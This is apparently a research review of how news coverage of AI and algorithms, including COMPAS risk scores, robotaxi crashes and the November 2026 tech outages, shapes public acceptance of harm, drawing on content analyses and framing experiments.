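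The gap is better established than this explanation for it. An article may be negative because it describes harm that AI caused, so adjusting for tone could remove some of the worry about AI that the researchers wanted to measure. They also measured tone by asking how the story represents AI, which makes little sense for an article that isn't about AI.

The other regions are also a doubtful baseline for judging whether The New York Times is too negative about AI. China Daily, one of the two Chinese outlets, is state-owned, and three Gulf outlets represent the whole Middle East. Journalists whose government hopes to lead the world in AI may have reasons for optimism that are unrelated to how safe AI is.

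The share of articles labeled cautionary also depends on which model labeled them. With one version of the prompt, Gemini had about a 65% chance of assigning a cautionary keyword to a North American article, and GPT-4o had a 48% chance. The keyword list also includes broad terms such as "trust" and "security", so an admiring article about software that catches bank fraud could count as cautionary. The regional difference is more reliable, because even the 5-point gap appeared with both models and remained when the researchers left out any one newspaper.

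In North America, articles about AI in politics, media, entertainment and law leaned negative, while those about health care, finance, retail and computer chips were generally more favourable. The same newspaper could therefore make its readers too strict about AI in elections and too lenient about AI in hospitals. The sample ends in September 2024, so it can't show whether coverage became more negative as polls did between 2025 and 2026.

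### Whose harm gets reported

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, studied which AI harms the press reports. They collected 31,252 articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 by outlets in the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. GPT-4o found at least one negative effect of AI in 12,385 of them, about 40%, and sorted the effects into seven types of risk. The researchers checked 50 articles by hand and found that GPT-4o had summarised the harms properly in 48.

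In the United States, 37.3% of the articles that reported harm mentioned social, economic or environmental damage, such as greater inequality. Deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks and disinformation, came second at 31.1%. In British outlets, misuse was slightly more common than social, economic and environmental damage, at 38.0% compared with 36.8%. In South Africa, the figure for social, economic and environmental damage was 44.6%. The share of articles that mentioned discrimination and toxic content ranged from 15.5% in India to 25.9% in Israel.

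The least covered type of risk, at 9.3% overall, was that people rely too heavily on AI or lose control of their own decisions. For example, a doctor might accept a wrong diagnosis from an AI system, or a caseworker might accept a wrong fraud warning. Responsibility is hardest to assign in these cases, yet readers get little help from the coverage in working out who is accountable.

Allaham and colleagues then divided the American outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. The figures for outlets at the two ends were:

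| Type of harm | Left-leaning outlets | Right-leaning outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Social, economic and environmental | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Deliberate misuse | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

Right-leaning outlets reported discrimination more often, although a 2018 study of the British press had found that left-leaning papers were the ones that stressed it. The two sides often meant different victims. Right-leaning outlets wrote about Google's Gemini depicting America's founding fathers as people of colour, and about chatbots that favour the left. Left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour, and about Porcha Woodruff, whom police wrongly arrested when she was eight months pregnant, after facial recognition software picked out her face. *Recognize the bias?* (Shaikh and Moran, 2022),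 a study of 451 articles from 23 US outlets, also found that partisanship shaped coverage of facial recognition.

Readers on both sides could agree that AI discriminates and still disagree about whom it harms and what to do about it. If a pollster asked how much "AI bias" they would accept, the two sides would interpret the question differently.

Right-leaning outlets supplied only 5.8% of the American articles, or about 460, so the percentages for those outlets are less certain than the others. The researchers also retrieved only 17.5% of the articles they had selected, partly because of paywalls. All four North American newspapers in Piper and Pearman's study charge their readers, so the two studies describe rather different parts of the press.

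### Algorithms that nobody calls AI

Neither study gives separate figures for risk scores or welfare algorithms, and their searches would have missed many reports about these systems. Piper and Pearman searched for "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), a related analysis of 42,853 articles, used 40 search terms, including "predictive policing" and "automated decision making" but not "algorithm" or "risk score". A report on Australia's Robodebt scheme, which automatically raised debts against welfare recipients, or on the formula that graded British school exams in 2020 could easily contain none of those 40 terms.

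There are fewer studies of algorithms specifically, and most are smaller. In *Examining media coverage of ethical dimensions of advanced algorithmic technology* (2026), Vilchez reports that coverage from 2015 to 2020 often discussed algorithmic bias, social justice and privacy, and usually balanced good outcomes against bad ones. In *Media Coverage of Predictive Policing* (2023), Camilleri, Ashurst and colleagues studied how the British press reported on software that rates individuals or maps where crime is likely. They chose the topic because scholars had paid much attention to the technology but little to its coverage.

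An analysis of 51 online articles about predictive software in American criminal justice found two main frames. In one, writers emphasized how hard it is to remove bias from the software and how likely the software is to perpetuate racial discrimination. In the other, they presented data as a way to prevent crime, especially in cities such as Chicago and New York. The second frame could plausibly raise tolerance for harm, since it encourages readers to weigh each wrongly flagged person against a crime that might otherwise have happened. Because the analysis was qualitative and covered only 51 articles, it is weak evidence of how common each frame was.

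Coverage may also make an algorithm's harm more acceptable without mentioning the algorithm. The Dutch tax authority used risk-detection software in an anti-fraud policy that wrongly treated an estimated 26,000 childcare benefit recipients as deliberate fraudsters. An official inquiry later criticised the press as well as politicians, according to DutchNews.nl (2024). In 2013 newspapers had reported that Bulgarian gangs were bringing people to the Netherlands to register for benefits. The inquiry found that journalists had parroted one another and hyped a more complicated reality, and the furore was one reason the tax office became more aggressive towards suspected fraud by foreigners.

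No content analysis of AI coverage would include those stories. They may still have mattered more than anything the Dutch press wrote about software, because they made fraud seem like the harm to worry about and made false accusations seem acceptable in the effort to stop it. But the inquiry's criticism is about the effect on politicians and officials, so it does not show how many false accusations the public would have tolerated.

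### COMPAS: one set of counts, two headlines

The best-known news story about a public algorithm is about COMPAS, software from Northpointe that rates how likely defendants are to reoffend. Most defendants answer a questionnaire when they arrive in jail, and the software converts their answers into scores that courts can consult. In May 2016 ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, published its findings on COMPAS under the headline *Machine Bias*, with a subheading that ends "And it's biased against blacks."

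Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016), in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, set out ProPublica's method. They took 7,214 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and checked who had a new arrest within two years. They counted medium and high scores together as "high risk". Their counts for the two largest groups were:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| High risk, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
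| High risk, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Total | 3,696 | 2,454 |

ProPublica started with the people who had no new arrest and asked how many of them COMPAS had rated high risk:

- Black defendants: 805 / (805 + 990) = 44.9%
- White defendants: 349 / (349 + 1,139) = 23.5%

This is the basis for ProPublica's statement that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals "at almost twice the rate" of white defendants.

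Northpointe and other defenders of COMPAS started instead with the people it had rated high risk, and asked how many of them had a new arrest:

- Black defendants: 1,369 / (1,369 + 805) = 63.0%
- White defendants: 505 / (505 + 349) = 59.1%

On this measure, a high-risk rating means about the same for both groups, and is if anything slightly more reliable for Black defendants. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp defended COMPAS in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, arguing that its scores predict about equally well for both groups. They used their title to accuse ProPublica of bad analysis, much as ProPublica had used its own to accuse the software of bias.

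Both calculations are correct. They count the same 805 Black defendants, who were rated high risk but had no new arrest. The first divides that number by the 1,795 Black defendants with no new arrest, and the second by the 2,174 rated high risk. The results differ so much because 51% of the Black defendants had a new arrest, compared with 39% of the white defendants. For every 1,000 Black defendants, COMPAS rated 588 as high risk, and 218 of those had no new arrest, or 45% of the 486 who had none. For every 1,000 white defendants, it rated 348 as high risk, and 142 of those had no new arrest, or 23% of the 606 who had none.

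Northpointe could not have fixed this by adjusting the scores. Suppose it had cut the false-alarm rate for Black defendants to the white rate of 23.5%, while 63% of their high-risk ratings still proved right. False alarms would have fallen from 805 to 421, but correct warnings would also have fallen from 1,369 to 716. COMPAS would then have missed 62% of the Black defendants who were arrested again, compared with 48% of the white ones. As long as two groups have different arrest rates and predictions are imperfect, no score can make the high-risk rating equally reliable for both and also equalise their rates of false alarms and missed cases.

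The two headlines are an example of emphasis framing, because readers can't work out the 45% from the 63% without the rest of the table. Headlines that said "63% had a new arrest" and "37% had no new arrest" would be equivalent.

Which figure matters more depends on the question. A judge wants to know how far to trust a high-risk rating, while a defendant who will not reoffend wants to know how likely he is to get one anyway. The defendant's question is closer to the issue of how much harm people will tolerate. Neither figure measures the harm a high-risk rating does to the defendant, such as extra weeks in jail.

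The scores may not have been fair even by the defenders' standard. Among defendants rated low risk, 35% of Black defendants were arrested again, compared with 29% of white defendants, so the rating was less reliable for Black defendants. ProPublica also reported that Black defendants tended to get higher scores than white defendants even after it controlled for criminal history, later arrests, age and gender. Arrests are an imperfect measure of crime. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same behaviour, some of the 1,369 warnings counted as correct reflected differences in policing rather than in offending.

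ProPublica made a mistake of its own, which Barenstein (2019) discovered three years later in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*. It had kept too many reoffenders in its data, which raised the overall share of defendants with a new arrest from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the mistake hardly changes the false-alarm rates, so ProPublica's main comparison still holds. But the reliability of a high-risk rating across all defendants would fall from ProPublica's 61% to about 52%.

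The correction also suggests a headline that neither side used. COMPAS was correct about two-thirds of the time overall, but rating every defendant low risk would have been correct about 64% of the time. The comparison is a little unfair to COMPAS, because rating everyone low risk would have missed every defendant who was arrested again. Still, a reader deciding how many false alarms to accept might want to know how little overall accuracy the score added.

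According to *Mapping the Public Debate on Ethical Concerns*, media articles describe algorithms as powerful, autonomous actors. ProPublica, for example, wrote that "the algorithm made mistakes". In Broward County, though, Northpointe wrote the questions, officials decided to use the scores and judges decided what to do with them. ProPublica's article also discusses the company and the judges, but someone who saw only the headline would not know whom to ask for an explanation of the 805 false alarms.

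### The outages of November 2026

When a series of technology failures hit the United States in November 2026, it was unclear whether AI had played any part, whereas nobody had disputed that COMPAS produced the scores. Microsoft's email and workplace tools failed on 11 November. Two days later a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network grounded planes nationwide for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. JPMorgan Chase had trouble processing payments on 16 November, and Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA) had failures the next day.

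Mathis (2026) covered the outages for The Week on 18 November, in *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* The only open question in the headline is whether such outages will continue, because the phrase "AI-driven" presents AI's role as fact.

A more careful Associated Press report, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), said that the government and five companies saw "no evidence of these disruptions being linked or related to a cyberattack". That statement does not mention AI, though it is easy to misremember as a denial that AI was involved. Only Microsoft ruled AI out, and only for its own outage, which it traced to a hidden defect in a network fix. The other companies gave the reporters no further comment.

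The outage had one indirect link to AI. AI had recently helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and the government had urged organisations to repair them. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that after these repairs some systems did "not come back up" as expected, and that this had happened at the NSA. The agency said only that the network went down during scheduled routine maintenance.

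According to Clayton, AI found a flaw, people repaired it, and a computer system failed to restart. Describing this as "AI-driven" is misleading and ignores any attack the repair may have prevented.

Grantham-Philips and colleagues also quote experts on AI's dangers. Raj Rajarajan of City St George's, University of London, expected more such incidents as AI use grows, because much of today's infrastructure was not designed for its demands. Justin Cappos of New York University said AI makes cyberattacks much easier to launch. Neither is quoted as blaming AI for the November outages, but a hurried reader could think their warnings explain what caused them.

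Later news made the confusion easier. Grantham-Philips and colleagues had opened their 19 November version with disruptions to email, banking and air travel. By 25 November the opening paragraph also included a cyberattack on an unclassified CIA system, which had just come to light. They explain further down that the other disruptions had no known connection to an attack, but the first paragraph lists them with the CIA attack.

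Stories like these can also distort the count of AI failures. An AI incident is an event in which someone *alleges* that an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, and incident databases rely heavily on news reports. A headline about "AI-driven outages" could therefore be enough to get a botched repair recorded as an AI failure. It would also draw attention away from the people who planned and tested the repair, who should have to explain why the NSA's network did not restart.

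## How much a single story changes acceptance

In survey experiments, reading one short favourable or alarming text about AI usually changes people's answers by a small to moderate amount, mostly on questions close to the text's subject. None of these experiments asked readers how much harm they would accept, so the results are only indirect evidence about tolerance for harm.

### From one sentence to a whole article

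Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, tested how single sentences affected support for AI in the March 2020 survey of 1,936 Americans described earlier. One group read that AI can make people safer and solve many of the world's problems. Another read that it could disrupt lives and even end humanity. A third group read both sentences, and a fourth read neither. On a scale from 0 to 4, support averaged 2.59 after the favourable sentence, 2.41 after the alarming one, 2.55 after both and 2.50 after neither. The researchers put the gap between the favourable and alarming sentences at *d* = 0.17, although their printed averages suggest nearly 0.2. Neither sentence alone changed support by more than chance could explain.

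Some participants also saw pictures of virtual assistants, friendly robots or murderous machines from films such as *The Terminator*. The pictures had no clear effect alone, but they did when combined with the sentences. Support averaged 2.70 among people who read the favourable sentence beside images of Siri and Alexa, and 2.22 among those who read the alarming one beside film villains. This difference, a *d* of nearly 0.6, probably overstates the effect because it compares the highest and lowest of 16 combinations, each seen by about 120 people. The result is still a reason to pay attention to illustrations, because film robots often accompany articles about AI.

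In May 2024 another team tested mock news articles of just over 400 words. The favourable article predicted more accurate diagnoses, better policing through facial recognition and personalised lessons. The alarming one covered the same subjects and warned, for example, that students might no longer learn to write. Compared with people who read no article, support for further AI development was 0.24 points higher among readers of the favourable article and 0.67 points lower among readers of the alarming one, on a scale from 1 to 7. The published p-values and group sizes imply a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, so these effects are roughly *d* = 0.14 and 0.38. The difference in effect between the two articles is about 0.5, more than twice the difference between the single sentences.

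The alarming article also raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points and agreement that scientists should understand every problem AI might cause before releasing more of it by 0.31 points. The favourable article changed neither answer. These results fit the view that news makes people too strict better than the view that it makes them too lenient.

The comparison with people who read nothing is less reliable than the comparison between the two articles, because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on their article. That filter applied to both article groups but not to the group that read nothing. This left 829 and 877 people in the article groups and 1,330 in the comparison group. If the groups started out equal in size, the researchers lost over a third of the people assigned an article, and those who remained may have been more patient or more interested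 in AI.

### From the article to the technology to the law

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans either no text or a paragraph about AI's effect on the environment. The favourable paragraph said that AI could cut energy use in US buildings by about 8% by 2050. The alarming one said that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity in a year as Ireland does. Participants answered on scales from −100 to 100:

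- **What does the text say AI's impact is?** The average was above +70 after the favourable paragraph and below −70 after the alarming one.
- **What do you think AI's impact will be?** Compared with people who read nothing, the average was 20.5 points higher after the favourable paragraph and 29.4 points lower after the alarming one.
- **Should AI companies face stricter environmental regulation?** Support was 4.2 points lower after the favourable paragraph, which could be chance, and 5.4 points higher after the alarming one.

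A gap of more than 140 points in what people had read produced a gap of 50 points in what they believed and less than 10 points in the regulation they wanted. If the five groups in the experiment were about the same size, the p-values imply a standard deviation of roughly 50 points on most questions. The gap would then be about *d* = 0.2 for regulation and, if answers about beliefs varied as much as the others, about *d* = 1 for beliefs.

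The alarming paragraph affected some views beyond its subject. Its readers expected AI's impact on humanity to be 10.5 points worse, while the favourable paragraph had no clear effect on that expectation. In the experiment by Hou and colleagues, people who read much longer warnings also became more negative about AI's impact on society.

Favourable coverage can have a larger effect than alarming coverage. The favourable paragraph, which was about buildings, raised support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15.4 points, while the alarming one lowered it by 6.3. Only the favourable paragraph made people keener on AI thermostats or less keen on ordinary ones. An article's subject may therefore matter as much as its tone. The source mattered little. Half the readers of each paragraph thought the information came from a scientist and half thought it came from a news article,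 but the changes in their beliefs about the environment differed by at most about two points.

A study of factory robots shows even more clearly that people react differently to an article than to the technology it describes. Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle (2026), in *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration*, showed 1,151 people in Germany one of six short mock newspaper articles. Each article gave a favourable or unfavourable account of how robots would affect jobs, workers' autonomy or safety. Readers' ratings of the favourable and unfavourable articles themselves differed by 69% on a scale from "negative" to "positive" and by 59% on one from "frightening" to "reassuring".

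Their views of the robots differed much less:

| Rating of factory robots, from 0 to 100% | After a favourable article | After an unfavourable article | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 61.4% | 55.8% | 0.3 |
| Benefits | 64.8% | 62.8% | 0.1 |
| Overall value | 60.0% | 56.8% | 0.2 |

A researcher who asked only about the article could have mistaken a strong reaction to the newspaper for a strong reaction to robots. Angry tweets after a robotaxi crash could likewise be reactions to the news coverage rather than to robotaxis.

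Even the small differences in this table may not come from framing in the strict sense. One safety article said robots could reduce serious injuries by 30%, and the other said robots could increase them by 30%. These articles contradict each other instead of stressing different facts, although Brauner and colleagues call this emphasis framing. Someone who thought robots were less safe after reading the second article was responding to evidence, even though it was invented.

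### Tweets, headlines and campaign messages

*Artists or art thieves?* (Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues, 2024) used real tweets about AI image generators in a survey of 1,035 Americans from December 2022. A tweet in which the founder of an AI company called AI art "real art" raised support by 0.23 points on a scale from 0 to 4 (roughly *d* = 0.2). A tweet from an artist who was "extremely concerned" lowered it by 0.28 points (roughly *d* = 0.3).

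The other two tweets came from news organisations, and neither changed support by more than chance could explain. CNN's tweet about artists furious that AI companies had used their work lowered support by 0.16 points. A New York Times tweet that gave both sides of a dispute over an AI-made picture that won an art prize lowered it by 0.08. With only about 200 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect, but it provides little evidence that one news headline can turn people against a technology.

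Headlines about AI catastrophe do not seem to make people forget AI's immediate harms, although some critics had worried that talk of human extinction would distract from problems such as biased algorithms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, report three experiments in which 10,800 people read headlines about AI as a catastrophe, its immediate harms or its benefits. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe, and this awareness persisted even after apocalyptic warnings, according to a University of Zurich statement. Reading doomsday headlines will not necessarily make people more lenient about a biased welfare algorithm.

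Harms closer to home may also be more likely to make people act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports message tests with 1,063 people in which risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and existential risk had the least. But mobilisation is also different from tolerance, since a parent might campaign for safer chatbots and still accept the current rate of robotaxi crashes.

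FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes three survey experiments with 7,867 Americans in 2022 and 2023. Participants answered questions after reading either one of 32 short messages or no message. The messages that FrameWorks recommends changed beliefs, such as whether biased AI causes harm, by about 2% to 7% compared with no message. With so many messages and several outcomes, a few results would be statistically significant by chance, so the largest effects would probably be smaller in a repeat of the study.

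FrameWorks also asked whether people should be able to sue companies whose AI products cause harm, and reports that none of its messages affected support for such policies. The messages resemble campaign leaflets more than news, and many end with a demand for regulation.

FrameWorks Institute tested concrete cases, the texts most like news reports, in focus groups with 36 people. In one case, police use software trained on past arrests, which sends more patrols to Black neighbourhoods that they already patrol too heavily. According to FrameWorks, participants saw that AI could help in some of these cases, but all agreed that it should not cause harm. Hardly anyone would disagree with that, so to find out how much harm people tolerate, a researcher has to offer them a choice in which some harm is unavoidable.

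### The form of the numbers

Equivalence framing, which presents the same fact in different words, can affect trust. *Framing Effects of AI Unemployment Information* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2022 experiment by Kim and Song on an AI that completed eight of ten tasks. People trusted the AI more when they read that it had an 80% success rate than when they read that it had a 20% error rate. The result concerns trust, not tolerance for errors.

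Wu and colleagues ran seven experiments in China on a forecast that AI would replace 58% of jobs by 2033. Some participants read a list of the sectors that would lose jobs. Others read the same list with a percentage for each sector, such as 8% from logistics and 7% from manufacturing. The percentages made AI seem less threatening, with a *d* of about 0.4 in each of four experiments. This happened even when the version with percentages predicted a higher total loss, 59% instead of 58%.

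Wu and colleagues suggest that people treat each sector on a list as further evidence that the losses will happen, but average the percentages when they see them. If the same is true of harm, a report that a welfare algorithm wrongly rejected 9% of applicants would sound worse if it only listed the groups affected, such as single parents, migrants and pensioners, than if it also gave a figure of 3% for each.

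The experiment may have partly measured participants' confusion. In English translation, the percentages are described as shares of the jobs that AI replaces, but they add up to 58% instead of 100%. The percentages also add information, so the experiment did not compare purely equivalent wordings.

None of these experiments compares a percentage with a frequency, such as "5%" with "5 in 100", or varies how a text states an injury rate. Such a test would be useful because the same rate could easily reassure or alarm a reader, depending on how it is stated. Waymo's rate of about 0.7 injury crashes per million miles means one crash in about 125 years for someone who travels 12,000 miles a year. For the whole fleet in the first half of 2026, it meant one crash about every three days, though that figure also depends on the size of the fleet.

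### Support can fall without tolerance changing

The experiments with detailed results measured the following:

| Experiment | Support or intended use | Perceived risks or benefits | Policy preferences | Tolerance for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bingaman and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Mock articles, May 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Brauner and colleagues | Yes, as overall value | Yes | No | No |
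| Brewer and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| FrameWorks Institute | No | Yes | Yes, but no effect reported | No |
| Wu and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Support is a poor measure of tolerance because it also depends on how much harm a person thinks a system does. Suppose Anna and Ben both believe that robotaxis have 2 injury crashes per million miles, and both would accept up to 3, so they support the cars. Then they read about a crash. Anna now believes the rate is 4 but would still accept 3. Ben still believes it is 2 but would now accept only 0.5. Both now oppose robotaxis, and a survey question about support would show the same change for each, even though only Ben's tolerance has fallen. If they then learned that Waymo's rate is about 0.7, Anna would support the cars again and Ben would not.

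The factory-robot study suggests that many readers are like Anna. The articles changed ratings of safety more than ratings of benefits, so part of the fall in the robots' overall value probably came from a belief that they were more dangerous. By contrast, the tweets about image generators changed support, but compared with reading no tweet, none clearly changed the belief that the software would take artists' jobs or steal their styles. Readers may have become more or less tolerant of those harms, or they may have changed their minds about whether the pictures were art, which was one of the questions in the measure of support.

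Brauner and colleagues came closest to studying how people weigh harm against benefit. They calculated how ratings of safety and benefits predicted the overall value people saw in robots. From this they concluded that after unfavourable news, risk often becomes a "dealbreaker" that large benefits cannot offset. If that were right, it would be important evidence that alarming news lowers tolerance. But their own numbers point to the opposite conclusion. With every rating on a scale from 0 to 1, their equation for people who had read an unfavourable article is:

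value = −0.091 + 0.687 × safety + 0.630 × benefits − 0.324 × safety × benefits

Their main results show the second term as negative and label it "risks", but the underlying scores measure safety. With the average ratings of 0.558 for safety and 0.628 for benefits, the equation above gives 0.57, which matches the average they report. Treating the term as risk, with a minus sign, gives a value below zero.

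The equation therefore implies that, after an alarming article, benefits mattered more to people who thought robots unsafe. For someone who rated safety at 0, raising benefits from 0 to 1 adds 0.63 to the robots' value. For someone who rated safety at 1, it adds 0.63 − 0.324, or about 0.31. After a favourable article, it adds about 0.45 whatever the safety rating. The difference between the two kinds of article is only modestly significant (p = 0.023), so this is weak evidence that alarming news makes people weigh benefits more heavily, and no evidence that it stops benefits from making up for risks.

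### Competing stories, fading effects and ordinary reading

People rarely hear only one side of a controversy for long, and Brewer and colleagues suggest that competing messages can cancel each other out. The two-sided New York Times tweet had no clear effect on support, but neither did CNN's one-sided tweet, so the Times tweet may just have been weak. People who read both of Bingaman and colleagues' sentences gave similar answers to those who read neither, but this doesn't show that the sentences cancelled out, because neither had a clear effect.

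A better test would combine two texts that each change opinion when read alone, such as the mock articles from 2024, and vary their order. Someone who reads about a crash and then, a few days later, about the safety record may end up with a different view from someone who reads them in the reverse order or in a single article.

It is also unclear how long the effects last. In most of these studies, participants answered questions straight after reading. Brewer and colleagues warn that the effects they found may be short-lived, and cite mixed evidence on whether seeing a message once has a lasting effect. The field experiment with online workers described earlier is a partial exception, because favourable comments about AI still seem to have had an effect days later.

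Short-lived effects could still matter if the stories keep coming. Suppose a crash story lowers support by 0.4 standard deviations, half of the remaining drop wears off each week, and a similar story appears every week. The total drop, measured just after each story, would grow from 0.4 to 0.6 to 0.7 and level off near 0.8. If later stories have less effect than the first, the total will be smaller. An experiment with one article cannot show whether they do.

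The researchers also took steps to make participants read carefully. FrameWorks left its messages on the screen for at least 30 seconds, and Brauner and colleagues kept only 1,151 of the 1,507 surveys started, partly because they removed people who rushed or failed attention checks. If only one in ten people outside an experiment read the alarming mock article and responded as the participants did, average support across the public would fall by 0.07 points on the scale from 1 to 7, which is too little for most polls to detect.

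Real news can also affect people more than a mock article does. A parent in Santa Monica who heard about the child hit by a Waymo may have followed the story for days, discussed it with other parents and passed the school on the way to work. None of these experiments included anything like that. They therefore probably overstate the effect of one article on the average member of the public, but may understate the effect of a long-running local story on the people who follow it.

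### How to test tolerance directly

Researchers could test whether a story changes tolerance by asking people about specific crash rates. They could tell participants that human drivers have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, then ask whether they would let robotaxis operate in their city at rates of 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8. The highest rate a person accepts is their limit. Because each question states the rate, the answers would not depend on how dangerous the person thinks the cars are now.

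After recording everyone's limit, the researchers would randomly assign people to one of four groups. The first would get a real crash story, the second a real story about the cars' safety record, the third both stories, and the fourth an unrelated article. Half of each group would have to read the assigned articles, while the other half would see the headlines on an ordinary-looking news page and could ignore them. Everyone would answer the questions about crash rates again immediately afterward and six weeks later.

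The study would have to be large. Brodeur and colleagues calculated that they needed 394 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* = 0.2. Detecting an effect half that size would take four times as many, or about 1,600 per group. In the 2020 survey, 38% of people did not return for the second round. With similar losses, each group would have to start with about 2,500 people, or 10,000 in all, slightly fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited. Comparing people who had to read with those who could choose would require even more people.

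Suppose the average limit starts at 2.0 in every group. A drop to 1.5 six weeks later among people who got the crash story, with no change among those who got the unrelated article, would support the view that bad news makes people stricter. A rise to 2.5 among people who got the safety story would support the view that good news makes them more lenient. If all four groups were back at 2.0, or if the limits changed only among people who had to read, the sceptics would have the better case. Even an average limit of 1.5 is well above Waymo's rate of about 0.7, so the researchers should also count how many people's limits had fallen below that rate.

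## Whether a machine's failure is judged more harshly than a person's

After reading about an algorithm's mistake, people tend to expect other algorithms to fail too. They generalize less readily from one person's mistake to other people, a difference researchers call algorithmic transference. But people also tend to feel less moral anger when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does, which is the algorithmic outrage deficit mentioned earlier. These findings seem to conflict, since the first suggests that people judge machines more harshly than humans and the second suggests more leniently. Both matter for news coverage because a reporter can often choose whether to write that "an algorithm" or officials cut someone's benefits.

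### From one algorithm to the next

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies with 3,724 people. In three of them, participants read adapted versions of real news articles about mistakes in public benefits. Half read that "an algorithm" had made the mistake, and half read that "a person" had.

One article was about Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy whose home care was cut by an algorithm in 2016 from 56 hours a week to 32. Participants who read this version rated how likely an algorithm working for Kentucky was to make wrong calculations, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely). Others read that a person had cut her care, and rated a person working for Kentucky. The other two articles covered Universal Credit, a British benefit for people on low incomes, and a Michigan system that falsely accused people of unemployment fraud.

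| Article and readers | Expected error | After an algorithm's mistake | After a person's mistake | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas care cuts, 205 online workers | Disability benefits in Kentucky | 5.32 | 4.84 | 0.36 |
| Universal Credit, 300 people matched to the US population | Social Security in Arkansas | 4.81 | 4.30 | 0.35 |
| Michigan fraud accusations, 202 people with technology jobs or training | Fraud checks in the reader's own state | 5.30 | 4.78 | 0.34 |

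The effect is fairly small but very consistent, and even people who worked in technology showed it. All six averages are above 4, the scale's midpoint, so readers had limited faith in people as well.

These three studies can't show how much of the gap the articles caused, because nobody rated an algorithm or a person without first reading about a failure. If people already expected algorithms to make more mistakes than clerks, the gap would have appeared anyway. The human versions were also a little strange. In one, the British benefit system relied on "a person" to calculate payments for people on low incomes, which few readers probably believed.

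### Why people lump algorithms together

Longoni and colleagues argue that people see algorithms as an outside group and generally think the members of such groups are all alike. They asked 502 participants how similar the algorithms (or people) doing this kind of work across the country were to one another. The average similarity rating was 5.60 out of 7 for algorithms and 4.46 for people (*d* = 0.96). In their statistical model, this perceived similarity accounted for about 70% of the gap in expected failures. Participants who scored well on a 16-question test about AI were no less prone to the effect.

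The researchers then tried to change this belief. In another study, some of the 403 participants read that states use different contractors, so their algorithms have very little in common. Without this note, expected failure averaged 5.28 for another algorithm and 4.39 for another person. With it, they averaged 4.64 and 4.45, a difference that chance could explain. The note was heavy-handed, but a reporter who knows that two agencies use different software could easily say so.

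Human oversight also removed the effect. Expected failure averaged 5.39 when an algorithm made the final decision, 4.60 when a person did, and 4.30 when an algorithm made an initial calculation and a person then decided. Such oversight could give false reassurance if the person approves whatever the software recommends.

Longoni and colleagues distinguish transference from a general dislike of algorithms, and the study with the note about contractors supports this distinction. But dislike seems to play some part. In a study of 400 people, the gap was clear only among those who scored above 3.17 out of 5 for discomfort with new technology. The average score was 3.41.

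It can be reasonable to expect one algorithm to fail because another did. Waymo's cars, for example, share software. Generalising from Arkansas to Kentucky makes less sense if the two states use unrelated systems. Longoni and colleagues think they probably do, because agencies either build their own systems or hire various contractors. But two states could buy from the same supplier, and readers may not be able to tell from a news story whether they did.

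People judge different AI systems differently. Participants in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) rated the minds and morality of 14 AI systems, and their ratings varied by system. But people may underestimate how uneven a single system's abilities can be. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expected an AI's different abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't.

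### Giving up on a machine after an error

Algorithm aversion usually means a preference for human judgment over an algorithm's, even when the algorithm performs better. Errors can trigger it. In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people had no preference between an algorithm and a human adviser when they didn't know how well either performed, according to Longoni and colleagues' summary. Seeing mistakes reduced people's willingness to rely on the algorithm more than their willingness to rely on the human. Later research suggests that this doesn't happen when the algorithm can learn.

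People judge an AI more harshly for some errors than for others. Raphael Raux and Bnaya Dreyfuss argue that people judge how hard a task is for an AI by how hard it would be for a human. In a summary reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?*, they report that people infer too much from an AI's failures at tasks humans find easy and its successes at tasks humans find difficult. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites a similar, earlier finding by Papenmeier and colleagues that people thought a predictive model was less accurate when it failed at tasks labelled "easy" than when it failed at tasks labelled "difficult" or "impossible".

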